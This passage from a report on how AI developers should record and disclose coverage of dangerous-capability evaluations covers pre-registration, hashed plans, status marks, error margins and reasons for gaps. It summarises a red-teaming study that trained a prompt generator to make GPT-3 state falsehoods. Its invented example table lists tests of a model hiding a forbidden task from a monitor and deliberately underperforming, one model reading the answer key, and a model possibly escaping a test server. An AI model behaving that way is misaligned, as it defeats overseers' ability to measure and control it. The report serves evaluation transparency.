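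The developer has to fix in the plan how much testing each row covers, or it could later merge a dropped test and a finished one into a single row. Readers should be wary of percentages of rows completed, because they depend on how the tests are divided. A developer with four finished evaluations and one dropped has completed 80%. If it splits one of the finished evaluations into twenty rows, the figure rises to 96% (23 of 24) without any more testing.

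### PREP-Eval step by step

PREP-Eval is a protocol for planning, running and reporting an evaluation. Its ten authors work mainly at universities, but two, writing in a personal capacity, are at the European Commission's AI Office. The protocol's structure comes from CRISP-DM, a late-1990s protocol for data-mining projects. Its pre-registration step comes from the sciences, including medicine, where most jurisdictions require researchers to register clinical trials in advance.

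The protocol has six phases. The right-hand column below is an addition, showing where each phase could feed a coverage table.

| Phase | What the evaluators do | Use in a coverage table |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose, the system under test and how precise the answer must be; list staff, budget, computing power and likely obstacles | Risk domain, planned model version, foreseeable reasons for gaps |
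| 2. Evaluation design | Compare the available methods, choose one and justify it, and decide how to analyse the results | Name and planned size of the test |
| 3. Project plan | Write a timetable, circulate the plan for comment and pre-register it | The date of the row |
| 4. Data collection | Set up the test, try it on a small scale, then run it in full, recording any changes | Status and model tested |
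| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, carry out the planned analysis, estimate the uncertainty and record any exclusions | Changes in size |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions, review what went wrong, and write a final report that explains every departure from the plan | Reason for any gap, effect on the safety conclusion |

Pre-registration is the last step of phase 3. The evaluators submit everything they have written so far, except sensitive or irrelevant details such as team members' names, to a repository that records the date. They can make the plan public, keep it private, or share it only with a review board or a secure third party. At the end of phase 6 they add the final report, so anyone with access can compare it with the plan.

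Carro and colleagues treat these two submissions as the desirable minimum. A team that wants a fuller record can keep the whole file in a version-control system, which stores every edit. If the team finds no suitable benchmark in phase 2, it may have to go back and rethink its goals. The protocol allows departures from the registered plan as long as the team explains them.

As part of Phase 1, the evaluators write down each thing that could go wrong, such as a loss of funding or a test that overruns, and how they would deal with it. This would make the column for reasons more believable. If a developer noted in March that it might not find enough biologists for a laboratory study, and said what it would do instead, readers would have more reason to believe the developer when it gives that explanation in June.

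PREP-Eval only partly suits frontier developers. It is designed mainly for small and medium-sized teams and, by its own account, probably can't cover everything a large laboratory does for a frontier model. It advises against using the protocol on very short timelines or for routine tests with well-understood methods, and suggests that human uplift studies may need a different protocol. Yet gaps are most likely in rushed tests and uplift studies. PREP-Eval describes the protocol as most valuable when the results will serve as evidence in an audit or a high-stakes decision, which is how developers use dangerous-capability evaluations.

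A reasonable compromise would be a short dated list of all the planned evaluations, with a full PREP-Eval file only for the few that matter most to the release decision. The list would also fill a gap in the protocol, which covers one evaluation project at a time and doesn't ask for a list of the others.

### One case: getting GPT-3 to make false statements

Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to six cases. One is an experiment, published in 2023, in which Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for prompts that would make OpenAI's GPT-3 produce false statements. Carro and colleagues fitted the experiment into the six phases afterwards, using the published paper.

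The goal was a varied set of prompts that would reliably get GPT-3 to produce statements most people know to be false. About 30% of its statements were already false in this sense, and the target was more than 70%. The team had contractors to label 20,000 statements, with ChatGPT as an alternative labeller. Carro and colleagues estimate that the work took six months. The risks they list for phase 1 include poor labels and prompts that work but are all alike.

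People labeled the 20,000 statements true, false or neither. The team trained a classifier on those labels, then used it to train a prompt generator by reinforcement learning. This method rewarded the generator for prompts that led to false statements and for prompts that differed from one another. Finally, the team compared 100 generated prompts with 100 ordinary ones.

GPT-3's completions were false 30% of the time with the ordinary prompts and 74% of the time with the generated prompts. When the team used ChatGPT's labels instead of people's, the rate appeared to rise from 17% to 76%, but the completions weren't noticeably untruthful. They tended to be toxic, or nonsense that resembled computer code, because the generator had learned to trigger errors in a weak classifier. Even the better generator's prompts were mostly about American politics and Russia, and when the team removed the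 reward for variety, 61 of 100 prompts were identical.

The reconstructed plan includes an analysis of how varied the prompts were, but the team had no measure of variety. The paper doesn't break the results down by subject or give any margin of error. If each of the 100 prompts produced one completion, the 95% confidence interval around 74% runs from about 65% to 82%, so the true rate could have been below the 70% target. In a coverage table, this evaluation would be "partly run", with the missing measure of variety as the reason.

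The team never pre-registered the experiment, so a reader can't check whether the team set the 70% target before or after seeing the 74% result. All five real cases in *PREP-Eval* have the same weakness, because none had a public plan before testing.

The sixth case is a hypothetical 18-week comparison of two face-recognition systems for airports and train stations. The first three weeks are for writing the plan and getting comments from experts and interested groups, including the police and civil rights organisations. Comments could catch errors like the one in the example itself, which gives the size of the test as 360,000 images. At one image per second, 1,000 hours of video gives 3.6 million.

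PREP-Eval includes no real example of a team that registered its evaluations before running them. However, according to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality.

### Dating a plan without publishing it

A developer may have good reasons not to publish its plan before testing. Attackers could learn which weaknesses the company is worried about, or competitors could learn that a new model is coming. The developer can still prove that it wrote the plan before testing by depositing a copy with someone else or publishing a cryptographic hash of it.

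A developer can deposit its list of planned evaluations in a repository such as the Open Science Framework, which records the date and can keep the file hidden until the developer releases it. The developer can also give the list to a government institute or an auditor. An institute that reads the plan can confirm the date, ask why a threat has no test, compare the plan with the finished report, and object if the developer never publishes the list. The public has to trust the institute, and the institute has to keep the plan secure.

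Publishing a hash of the plan requires less trust. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, 64 characters long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string. The developer publishes the string in March, somewhere with a reliable date, and the plan itself in June. Anyone can then run the function on the plan and check that the strings match.

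The developer must keep the exact file, since saving it again in another format would change the hash. It should also add a long random string to the text. Otherwise an outsider could guess the contents of a short, predictable plan and use the hash to confirm the guess.

The developer could keep some rows secret by hashing each row separately, with its own random string. It could publish 30 hashes in March, reveal 27 rows in June, and show the other three only to an auditor. Readers would at least know that three more existed.

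A matching hash proves that this file existed by the date the hash was published, but not that it was the developer's only plan. A developer could publish hashes of five lists in obscure places and later reveal whichever list fitted the results best, so it should announce a single hash for each model where everyone can see it. A hash also doesn't oblige the developer to reveal the plan, although announcing a hash and never revealing the plan would look bad.

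Neither method shows that testing had not already started. This is a serious weakness for AI evaluations, because a developer can run many benchmarks in an afternoon and register the plan that evening. Vaccaro would have researchers sign a statement that they have not begun collecting data. They could still lie, but the consequences of being caught would be worse. Carro and colleagues rely on feedback from reviewers. If reviewers can insist on even small changes to the plan, a team that has already finished testing will have results that don't match the revised version. A developer could combine these safeguards by publishing a hash of the plan and giving the plan to an institute with the time and authority to ask for changes.

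### Changing the list

PREP-Eval requires evaluators to explain in the final report how the plan changed after testing started, but it doesn't specify how to show the changes in a table. The simplest rule is to keep every row in the list and date every change. The examples below are invented.

| Change | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adds a row with its own date, marked as an addition | 14 April: adds a test of fraudulent emails after the model proves unexpectedly persuasive |
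| Replacement | Marks the old row "dropped", adds a new row, and links the two | 20 April: a vendor withdraws its hacking challenges, and the developer uses another vendor's |
| Removal | Keeps the row and marks it "dropped", with the date and reason | 2 May: cancels a laboratory study because too few volunteers signed up |
| Change of size | Leaves the original number beside the new one | 5 May: cuts a biology test from 100 questions to 60 |

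Each entry should also state what the developer knew at the time. If a developer cut a test from 100 questions to 60, a reader would want to know whether it did so for budget reasons before anyone had run the test, or after the model had done alarmingly well on the first 60. If the developer dated its original plan with a hash or a deposit, it should do the same for each new version.

Developers can prepare for some changes. Vaccaro allows plans in stages if researchers set the rules for moving between stages beforehand. In one example, researchers give the model more context if it gets less than 20% right in a pilot, and switch to harder questions if it gets more than 90% right. A safety team could use the same approach for tests that are close to saturation. Before testing, it would list an easy and a hard set of hacking challenges and commit to running the hard set if the model solves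 more than 90% of the easy one. If the model doesn't, the team would mark the hard set "dropped" and give the unmet condition as the reason.

### Tests that nobody can plan in detail

Some of the most useful safety testing is exploratory. An expert spends a day with a model, notices something odd and follows it up. Nobody can write down in advance what that expert will find, and a strict plan might discourage people from looking.

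Researchers who run experiments on AI agents are having a similar argument about pre-registration. Vaccaro accepts that unplanned exploration has produced some of the field's most important findings. The proposed solution is to let researchers explore freely and label the results as exploratory. They can then test a surprising finding in a second, pre-registered experiment, which makes it more credible than if they had pretended to expect it. Carro and colleagues also say that pre-registration leaves room for exploration, but concede that their full protocol doesn't suit purely exploratory work.

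In a coverage table, the developer can specify the planned testing without predicting what it will find. A row might read "red-teaming for biological misuse: six biologists, 40 hours each, model without safeguards". If the biologists stop after 25 hours each, the developer marks the row "partly run", whatever they found. Anything they discover by following a hunch goes into the report as an exploratory result.

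The exploratory label should count against reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a tester gets a model to carry out a cyberattack once, the model can do it, whether or not the test was planned. If an unplanned test finds nothing, readers need to know how many other unplanned tests the team ran and what those found.

Researchers also disagree about whether cheap experiments need to be registered. John Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, argued in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, it is "hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can keep trying variations until one gives the answer they want. The reply is convincing for benchmarks, which a developer can cheaply rerun with new prompts. Uplift studies are too expensive for almost anyone to repeat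 until they get the result they want, so a dated list is useful mainly because it lets readers find out if a planned study never took place.

A dishonest developer could still try many versions of a test and register only the one with the best results. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers are asked to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and on which models. A developer could put the same information in the row for each test, for example "fifteen prompts tried on an earlier checkpoint before the plan". It could lie about this too, but that would be a specific false statement that its own test logs and staff could contradict.

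## Marking each evaluation as run, partly run, run on an earlier model or dropped

After testing, the developer has to give every row of its dated plan one of four marks. It will often be tempted to write "run", since the word ordinarily covers a team that gave the model only 60 of 200 planned questions, or one that gave all 200 to a version from two months before release. None of the standards compared earlier defines the four marks, so the rules below are this report's own. They are meant to lead two people with the same plan and test records to the same mark.

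Three questions, asked in this order, settle most rows. If the answer to all three is yes, the mark is "run".

| Question | Mark if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did the test produce any valid result that the developer uses to judge the release model? | Dropped |
| Does any of that evidence come from the release model, the exact version that the developer deploys? | Run on an earlier model |
| Did the developer give that model the whole planned test, with the planned questions, repeats, tools and prompting? | Partly run |

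"Planned" refers to the first dated version of the plan. A developer that cuts a test from 200 questions to 60 the day before running it still marks the test "partly run". Otherwise, it could mark any shortened test as "run" by editing the plan first.

Some rows have mixed evidence. Suppose a team runs the full test on a checkpoint in March and 20 questions on the release model in May. The row is "partly run", and the developer lists both runs under the model tested. A developer could abuse this rule by asking the release model a single question, so the mark should always include numbers, such as "partly run: 1 of 200", to show readers how much of the test was run on that model.

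If the developer uses an earlier model's score to draw conclusions about the current one, the row is "run on an earlier model", and readers need the estimate of the difference between the models described in STREAM's criterion 3(i). If the developer retired the test because it was saturated, and draws no conclusion from the old score, the row is "dropped". A test run on a checkpoint is still "run on an earlier model", even if the developer always planned it that way, because readers want to know about the model they are using.

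The marks show how much of the planned testing took place, not how worrying the results were. If a team stops a hacking test early because the model broke into six of the first ten servers, the row is marked "partly run", even though those ten attempts already show that the model can break into servers. If the team had planned to stop after six successes, the row is marked "run".

### Hard cases

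A row is "partly run" if the developer used fewer questions or fewer repeats than planned. A developer short of time should usually cut repeats, because cutting questions usually adds more noise to the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits this noise into two parts: which questions happen to be in the test, and how inconsistently the model answers the same question. Repeats reduce only the second part. In the paper's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the score, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it. By the same formula, 200 questions asked once give half the variance of 50 questions asked four times, though both take 200 answers.

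That advice fails when the score is the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts, as in many hacking tests. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 79% chance of solving it within 30 attempts but only a 40% chance within 10. Cutting the attempts lowers the score itself, which makes the model look safer.

**A run stopped by a software fault.** If the team fixes the fault and finishes the test on the release model, the row is "run". If the team never finishes the test, the row is "partly run" when some results are valid and "dropped" when none are. Retrying can distort a score, though. *Handling Errors*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its evaluation software, Inspect, warns about faults that occur only on certain kinds of question. Retries give the model extra attempts at those questions, which may improve its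 chance of success. The institute advises users to check whether results on the retried questions differ noticeably from the rest.

An evaluation should be marked "partly run" if the team used weaker elicitation than planned, even if every question was answered. For example, a plan might give the model web search, software for working in steps, and five attempts at each of 200 questions, but the team runs out of time and asks each question once without those tools. McCaslin and colleagues show how large the effect could be with an invented model that scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra supporting software, a higher limit on computation and the best of five answers. In that example, a developer that planned the stronger set-up but used the standard one would report a score about 16 points too low.

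Many capability tests call for a variant of the model without safeguards. If the developer planned to use this variant and made it from the finished release model, the row is "run", with the variant named under the model tested. By a strict reading, the variant is never the release model because nobody deploys it, but a table that could never mark these tests "run" would be useless. If the developer made the variant from an older checkpoint, the row is "run on an earlier model".

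If the developer tests only the model with safeguards, the row for the variant without safeguards is marked "dropped". A low score from a model with safeguards may be mostly due to refusals. Inspect doesn't treat a refusal as an error by default, so a refused question normally counts as a failure in the score. A model that refused 150 of 200 questions and answered 40 of the other 50 correctly would score 20%, although it was right on 80% of the questions it attempted.

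When a developer replaces a planned test with another, the original test's row is marked "dropped", even if the new test is better. Otherwise the developer could swap a hard test for an easy one and still mark every row "run".

It is less obvious when a change creates a new test. McCaslin and colleagues note that for its report on the o3 model, OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols, as open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. A developer making such a change can check whether the danger threshold in its plan still makes sense. A score of 60% on multiple-choice questions is not equivalent to 60% on open-ended ones, so a developer that made this change after dating its plan would need a new row.

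An evaluation can produce invalid results, for example because the grading software has a bug or the model found the answers online. If the fault affects only some results, the developer marks the row "partly run" and counts the valid ones. If it affects all of them, the developer marks the row "dropped" and notes in the reason that the test took place. Invalid results provide no evidence about the model, so this label is appropriate even if it seems harsh on a team that did the work. Developers could also misuse the rule to discard an alarming score, so the row should state whether the team knew the score when it threw the results out.

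How bad results are removed also affects the score. According to UK AISI's *inspect log*, a user can exclude a question from a finished run or score it as an empty attempt. Suppose a model got 24 of 60 questions right, and ten of its failures came from a broken test server. Excluding those ten gives 24 of 50, or 48%. Counting them as empty attempts, which would normally score zero, leaves the score at 40%. Exclusion is the better choice in a dangerous-capability test, because the model never had a fair chance to answer those questions. Either way, Inspect keeps the earlier score and records who changed it and why.

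### Taking the status from run logs

Developers can fill in the status column from the log that evaluation software writes of each run, rather than from memory. The entries below come from UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the technical reference for Inspect's logs, except for those in the right-hand column, which were added for this report.

| Entry in the log | What it contains | Use in a coverage table |
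|---|---|---|
| Status | Started, success, cancelled or error | Whether the run reached its end |
| Total and completed samples | Questions times repeats, and how many finished without error | The numbers in "partly run: 60 of 200" |
| Limit, sample IDs and epochs | A cap on the number of questions, a list of chosen questions, and the number of repeats | Whether somebody shortened the test before starting it |
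| Model and revision | The model's name and the version of the test code | Model tested |
| Configuration updates | Settings changed during the run, by whom and when | Signs of weaker elicitation, such as a shorter time limit |
| Invalidation | Results declared invalid, with the date and often a reason | Invalid results |

After an ordinary programming error, Inspect marks the log "error" and keeps the finished questions. If the whole process stops suddenly, for example in a power cut, the log stays at "started" and may lack some finished answers. Inspect holds those in a separate database for three days, and a team that doesn't recover them in time could lose part of a test the model had completed.

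UK AISI's *Log Files* tells users to check for "success" before they analyse any results. But "success" in a log doesn't mean "run" in a coverage table:

- A run that somebody limited to 60 questions at the start can end in "success" after 60 questions.
- Inspect normally stops at the first failed question, but users can tell it to tolerate failures, for example in up to 10% of questions. In a test of 200, as many as 20 could then be missing from the score.
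- After a crash, users can write off the questions that were still in progress. If every other question is finished, the log ends in "success". Questions that hang are probably long and complicated ones, so this loss isn't random.

A score can be based on fewer questions than the model was asked. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example of a run with four questions. The model gets one right and one wrong, the scoring software crashes on the third, and a second AI model, used as the grader, returns an unreadable verdict on the fourth. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, based on two questions. It counts only one question as unscored because it lists the crash separately, so a developer should report the number of questions scored in the table.

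An "error" log, by contrast, can make a test look less complete than it is. When a user retries a failed run, Inspect writes a new log with the same task number and leaves the old one in place, so a completed test may also have a failed log. Inspect can list the failed and cancelled runs that nobody later completed, and this list is a good first draft of the "partly run" rows.

Other evaluation programs record some of the same facts. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, has a setting that limits the number of questions. EleutherAI's *Entry Points* advises users to "only use this for testing", and the program stores the limit in its results with the date and the code version. One results file that a user uploaded to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, lists 164 questions in the original test and 164 used. STREAM's criterion 2(i) is to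 report the same two numbers. The run statistics that Stanford NLP hosts for HELM, another evaluation program, include the share of answers cut off at the length limit. A high share suggests that the test understates what the model can do.

To compare logs from several programs, an outsider would need a common format. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes one, with a record for each run linked to a record for each question. It also separates the evaluation date from the record's creation date, which would help readers tell whether a test took place before the release.

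Evaluation software doesn't log tests that nobody started, so the developer has to compare the logs with the plan to find dropped tests. The developer also has to match the model name in each log to the release model, since teams often test under internal names. Manual red-teaming and studies with human participants may leave no such logs, even when they are run.

### How much a partial run can support

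Suppose a developer planned 200 questions about laboratory work but ran only 60, and the model got 24 right, a score of 40%. Miller gives the standard error of such a score as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. Here that is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60), or about 6.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, about 12 points either way. If the developer had run all 200 questions and the model had scored the same, the margin would be about 7 points.

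| Questions run | Score | Margin | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | ±12 points | 28% to 52% |
| 200 | 40% | ±7 points | 33% to 47% |

If the developer's level of concern is 50%, the full test would have shown with reasonable confidence that the model was below that level, but the partial run is not enough to show this.

The formula is an approximation that works best for large tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such approximations for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. One alternative is the Wilson score interval, which *CogniLoad* (2025), a paper on a reasoning benchmark, uses for its error bars. For a score of 24 out of 60, it gives a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 53%. The choice of formula makes little difference here, but it would matter more with 20 questions or a score close to 0% or 100%.

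Both calculations assume that the 60 questions were selected at random. If they weren't, the margin can't be used to estimate how the model would do on the other 140. The final score could be anywhere from 24 out of 200 (12%), if the model failed all of those, to 164 out of 200 (82%), if it answered them all correctly.

The questions in a shortened test are often not a random sample of the full set. A limit of 60 will usually select the first 60 questions in the file, which may be the easiest, unless somebody has shuffled them. Shuffling doesn't fully solve the problem for a run that stops halfway. Programs work on many questions at once, so those still unfinished when the run ends tend to be the long ones. A developer that expects to run short of time should draw a random subset in advance and finish all of it.

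Related questions also widen the margin of error. Miller found that the standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, was three times as large after accounting for this grouping. If the 60 laboratory questions cover 12 protocols with five questions each, and the model gets all five right or all five wrong on each protocol, the test has only 12 independent questions. The margin then grows from 12 points to about 28.

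### How much an earlier model's score can support

Suppose a test of planning chemical syntheses has a level of concern of 50%. The developer ran the test on a March checkpoint, which scored 41%, but not on the release model. It ran a general chemistry benchmark on both models, and the score rose from 60% for the checkpoint to 68% for the release model. This is one of the comparisons that McCaslin and colleagues accept.

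The 8 points can't simply be added to 41% to give 49%, just under the level of concern, because a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another. The second test shows that the release model is probably better, but there are several equally reasonable ways to estimate its score on the first.

| Assumption about the improvement | Calculation | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| The model gains the same number of points | 41 + 8 | 49% |
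| The score grows in the same proportion | 41 × 68/60 | 46% |
| The model corrects the same share of its wrong answers (8 of 40, or 20%) | 41 + 20% of 59 | 53% |

One estimate is above the level of concern and two are below it, and the comparison gives no reason to prefer any of them. The release model may also have improved at different things. Extra training on textbook chemistry could raise the second score without helping the model plan a synthesis, while training on long, multi-step tasks could help it plan one without raising that score.

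The 8-point gain is uncertain. If the second test has 200 questions, Miller's formula for the difference between two models gives a margin of about 9 points, so the true gain could be anything from slightly below zero to 17 points. The developer can reduce this margin by comparing the versions question by question, because both tend to get the same questions wrong. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to about 7 points. The checkpoint's 41% is also uncertain, with a margin of nearly 10 points if the test had 100 tasks.

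In the row, the developer can state that the checkpoint scored 41%, that scores on a general chemistry test rose from 60% to 68% between the checkpoint and the release model, and that the release model may score above 50%. It can't state that the release model is below the level of concern.

An earlier result supports a stronger claim when the score is far below the level of concern. If the checkpoint had scored 12%, the same three calculations would give 20%, 14% and 30%, all far below 50%. The developer could then reasonably argue that only a much larger improvement on this test would bring the model to the level of concern. When the gap is narrow, even a short test of the release model is better evidence than a detailed argument from the checkpoint's score, because it measures the model being released.

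### A complete table

The table below applies these rules to an invented model, Larch, with 12 planned evaluations in five risk domains. The two partial results in biology and chemistry are those calculated above. "Unguarded" means a variant of the release model without safeguards.

| Risk domain | Evaluation | Planned version and size | Status | Model tested | Reason for any gap | Effect on the safety conclusion |
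|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Knowledge of dangerous pathogens | Version 2, 300 questions | Run | Release model, unguarded | None | None |
| Biology and chemistry | Refusal of weapons requests | Version 1, 150 requests | Run | Release model | None | None |
| Biology and chemistry | Laboratory troubleshooting | Version 1, 200 questions | Partly run: 60, chosen at random | Release model, unguarded | Expert graders were available for one week instead of three | Score of 40%, ±12 points; could be above the 50% level of concern |
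| Biology and chemistry | Planning chemical syntheses | Version 3, 100 tasks | Run on an earlier model | March checkpoint, unguarded | The contractor's secure test site closed in April | Checkpoint scored 41%; the release model may be above 50% |
| Cyber | Short hacking challenges | Version 4, 80 challenges, ten attempts each | Run | Release model, unguarded | None | None |
| Cyber | Finding flaws in published code | Version 1, 40 programs | Run | Release model, unguarded | None | None |
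| Cyber | Attack on a simulated company network | Version 2, 12 networks, five attempts each | Partly run: one attempt on each network | Release model, unguarded | Each attempt took two days | Score probably too low; can't rule out attacks without human help |
| Automated AI research | Machine learning engineering | Version 1, seven tasks | Run | Release model | None | None |
| Automated AI research | Reproducing research papers | Version 1, 20 papers | Run on an earlier model | March checkpoint | Final training used up the computing budget | Small: the checkpoint scored 5% against a level of concern of 40% |
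| Deception | Hiding a forbidden task from a monitor | Version 2, 500 scenarios | Partly run: 310 valid results | Release model | A grading fault spoiled 190 results | No evidence on long scenarios, which were all among the 190 |
| Deception | Deliberately doing badly on tests | Version 1, 60 tasks | Dropped | Release model; all results invalid | The model could read the answer key | No evidence on this behaviour |
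| Persuasion | Changing people's opinions | Version 1, 400 participants | Dropped | None | Ethics approval arrived after the release | No evidence in this domain |

Similar statuses can have very different consequences. Both tests of the March checkpoint are marked "run on an earlier model", but the 5% score in AI research leaves a wide gap, while the 41% score in chemistry leaves almost none. The deception test produced 310 valid results, 62% of the number planned, but the developer can conclude nothing from them about long scenarios. The laboratory test produced only 30% of its planned results, but because they were selected at random, readers can calculate how uncertain the overall result is.

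### Three ways to count coverage

Larch's developer might want to sum up the table in one figure. It could choose among at least three:

- Evaluations run in some form: 10 of 12, or 83%.
- Evaluations run in full on the release model: 5 of 12, or 42%.
- Risk domains with at least one full run on the release model: 3 of 5, or 60%.

All three figures are correct, so a developer could publish only the first and truthfully report 83% coverage. That figure counts one attempt on each simulated network the same as the five planned, and tests of the March checkpoint the same as tests of the release model. The 42% figure understates coverage because it counts the 60 random laboratory questions as zero, like the persuasion study that was never run. The 60% figure counts cyber as covered because the short challenges and code review were completed, although the test closest to a real attack was only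 partly run.

None of the figures weights the tests by importance. Suppose the developer had completed the persuasion study and dropped the network attack test. The share run in some form would still be 83%, the share run in full would rise from 42% to 50%, and the share of domains with a full run would rise from 60% to 80%. But readers would have lost the only evidence on whether Larch can attack a whole network by itself.

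A developer can also raise all three figures by planning fewer evaluations. If Larch's developer had never listed the two dropped evaluations, it could report, with no additional testing, that it ran 10 of 10 evaluations in some form (100%), ran 5 of 10 in full (50%), and had a full run in 3 of 4 domains (75%).

A count by domain is a safer summary. It takes only a few lines, and readers can see at once that neither deception nor persuasion had a complete test.

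| Risk domain | Planned | Run | Partly run | Run on an earlier model | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cyber | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Deception | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Persuasion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All domains | 12 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

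## Giving reasons for gaps and withholding dangerous details

In the Larch table, the developer's reason for dropping its persuasion study is "Ethics approval arrived after the release". A reader of a real table could learn little from that reason. The developer could truthfully give it whether it had applied in January and met an unusually slow ethics board or had applied a week before the release, knowing that approval would come too late.

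### Eight reasons and the evidence each one needs

STREAM comes closest to listing acceptable reasons in its rule for tests without a human comparison group. McCaslin and colleagues expect most valid explanations to be either that the comparison was infeasible, because of cost, law or safety, or that it would have been uninformative, for example because earlier models had already far outscored experts. For full credit, the developer must add supporting details, such as the legal advice it took or a rough cost.

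The list below extends that rule to whole evaluations. The first four reasons explain why a test couldn't be run, and the last four explain why its result wouldn't have been very informative.

| Reason | What the developer should state | What should make a reader doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | When the team received the model, when the test was due to start, and who could have delayed the release | The team had the model for weeks before it began |
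| Cost | A rough price and the budget available | The developer paid for dearer tests of smaller dangers |
| No access to the right model or experts | Whom it asked, when, and what they answered | The request went out days before the release |
| Safety or security incident | The date, what happened, which tests stopped, and the condition for restarting them | Unrelated tests stopped too |
| Saturated test | The latest scores and the harder test that now covers the same danger | The table has no harder test |
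| Flawed test | How many items are faulty, who found the faults, and whether they push scores up or down | The developer looked for faults only after an alarming score |
| Capability judged out of reach | The easier test that the model failed, with its score | The evidence comes from an older model or from weak elicitation |
| Replacement by a better test | The row for the new test and the evidence that it is better | The new test is easier or covers a different danger |

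The last four reasons need stronger evidence than the first four. A developer that cites lack of time admits that it doesn't know what the test would have found, but one that says a capability is beyond the model is claiming that readers lost nothing when the test was skipped.

Lack of time nearly always means somebody set a release date and declined to move it, so the row should name the person or committee who made that decision. Cost is also partly a choice, and a figure helps readers judge it. In a fictional study that McCaslin and colleagues use as a model answer, 15 experts work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, which comes to at most $24,000 in base pay. "Too expensive" would be a poor reason for a large developer to drop a study of that size, but a better one for dropping a laboratory study that occupies hundreds of volunteers for weeks.

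An incident that stops a test can also be a result of the test. If a developer writes only "stopped after a security incident", readers can't tell whether an outsider broke into the test server or the model escaped from it. An escape is evidence about the model and belongs in the last column, even if the test produced no score.

To show that a model lacks a capability, a developer needs a test easy enough that a model with the capability would be expected to pass. In another example answer by McCaslin and colleagues, a fictional developer uses a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because answering the questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the skill,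 so more testing is needed. A developer could reasonably skip an expensive laboratory study if the model scored 35% on the easy test, but not if it scored 70%.

Judgements that a test is out of a model's reach go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A developer that skips a test for this reason should therefore give the date of the evidence and name the model it came from.

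If a developer drops a hacking test because it is saturated, as Cybench was for Anthropic, it can't enter "none" under the effect on the safety conclusion. The model has already passed the test, so the developer has lost a way to measure how far the model's hacking ability exceeds it.

### Why "not applicable" is a weak reason

Companies have had to explain gaps in other kinds of reports for years. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) writes standards for reporting a company's effects on the economy, the environment and people. GRI (2021), its basic rulebook, lists the only four accepted reasons for leaving out required information, and companies must give a specific explanation for each. The published text still included these rules in July 2026. The right-hand column below adds gaps in AI testing that would fit each reason.

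| Reason GRI permits | Explanation GRI requires | Comparable gap in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | Why the requirement doesn't apply | A test of image inputs, planned before the developer removed that feature from the model |
| Legal prohibitions | The specific prohibitions | Export rules that bar the experts the test needs |
| Confidentiality constraints | The specific constraints | A finished test whose results a vendor's contract keeps private |
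| Information unavailable or incomplete | What is missing and why, the steps the company is taking to obtain it, and when it expects to have it | A study still unfinished at release |

GRI defines "not applicable" narrowly. A foundation with no shareholders can use it for a question about controlling shareholders, but a company with no human rights policy has to report that the policy doesn't exist, because GRI expects every organisation to have one. GRI settled on this rule after an earlier draft had required "not applicable" for missing policies as well.

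Google's "N/A" entries for the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro would fail the final rule, because the three risk domains applied to the model and Google had tests for them. "Information unavailable or incomplete" would fit better, and Google would then have had to say what was missing, why, and when it expected to have it.

GRI also warns companies to use the last two reasons only in exceptional cases, because frequent use makes a report less credible. Readers can judge a coverage table the same way. A developer that blames a contractor for one gap is believable, but blaming five contractors for five gaps suggests that it planned badly or didn't much want the results.

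Larch's developer could have given either of these reasons for its missing persuasion study:

- **Weak:** "Not applicable."
- **Adequate:** "We applied to the university ethics board on 20 March (reference 114). It approved the study on 9 June, a week after release. On 28 May our release committee decided not to wait. We have no other evidence on persuasion and draw no conclusion about it. The study starts in September."

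The adequate version is about fifty words long. It names evidence that an outsider could ask to see, the body that made the decision, the dates, and the effect on the safety conclusion. Its last sentence follows GRI's rule on unavailable information and gives readers a date after which they can complain. The reason may still be bad. Ten weeks was perhaps too little time to allow for ethics approval, and the committee could have postponed the release by a month or two, but readers now know enough to argue about it.

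GRI requires companies to collect their reasons for omissions in one index. The *Global Reporting Initiative Content Index* for 2022 from Clariant, a chemicals company, has separate columns for the requirement omitted, the reason and the explanation. Splitting the coverage table's reason column in the same way would let readers sort the rows by type of reason.

### Justifying what is included as well as what is left out

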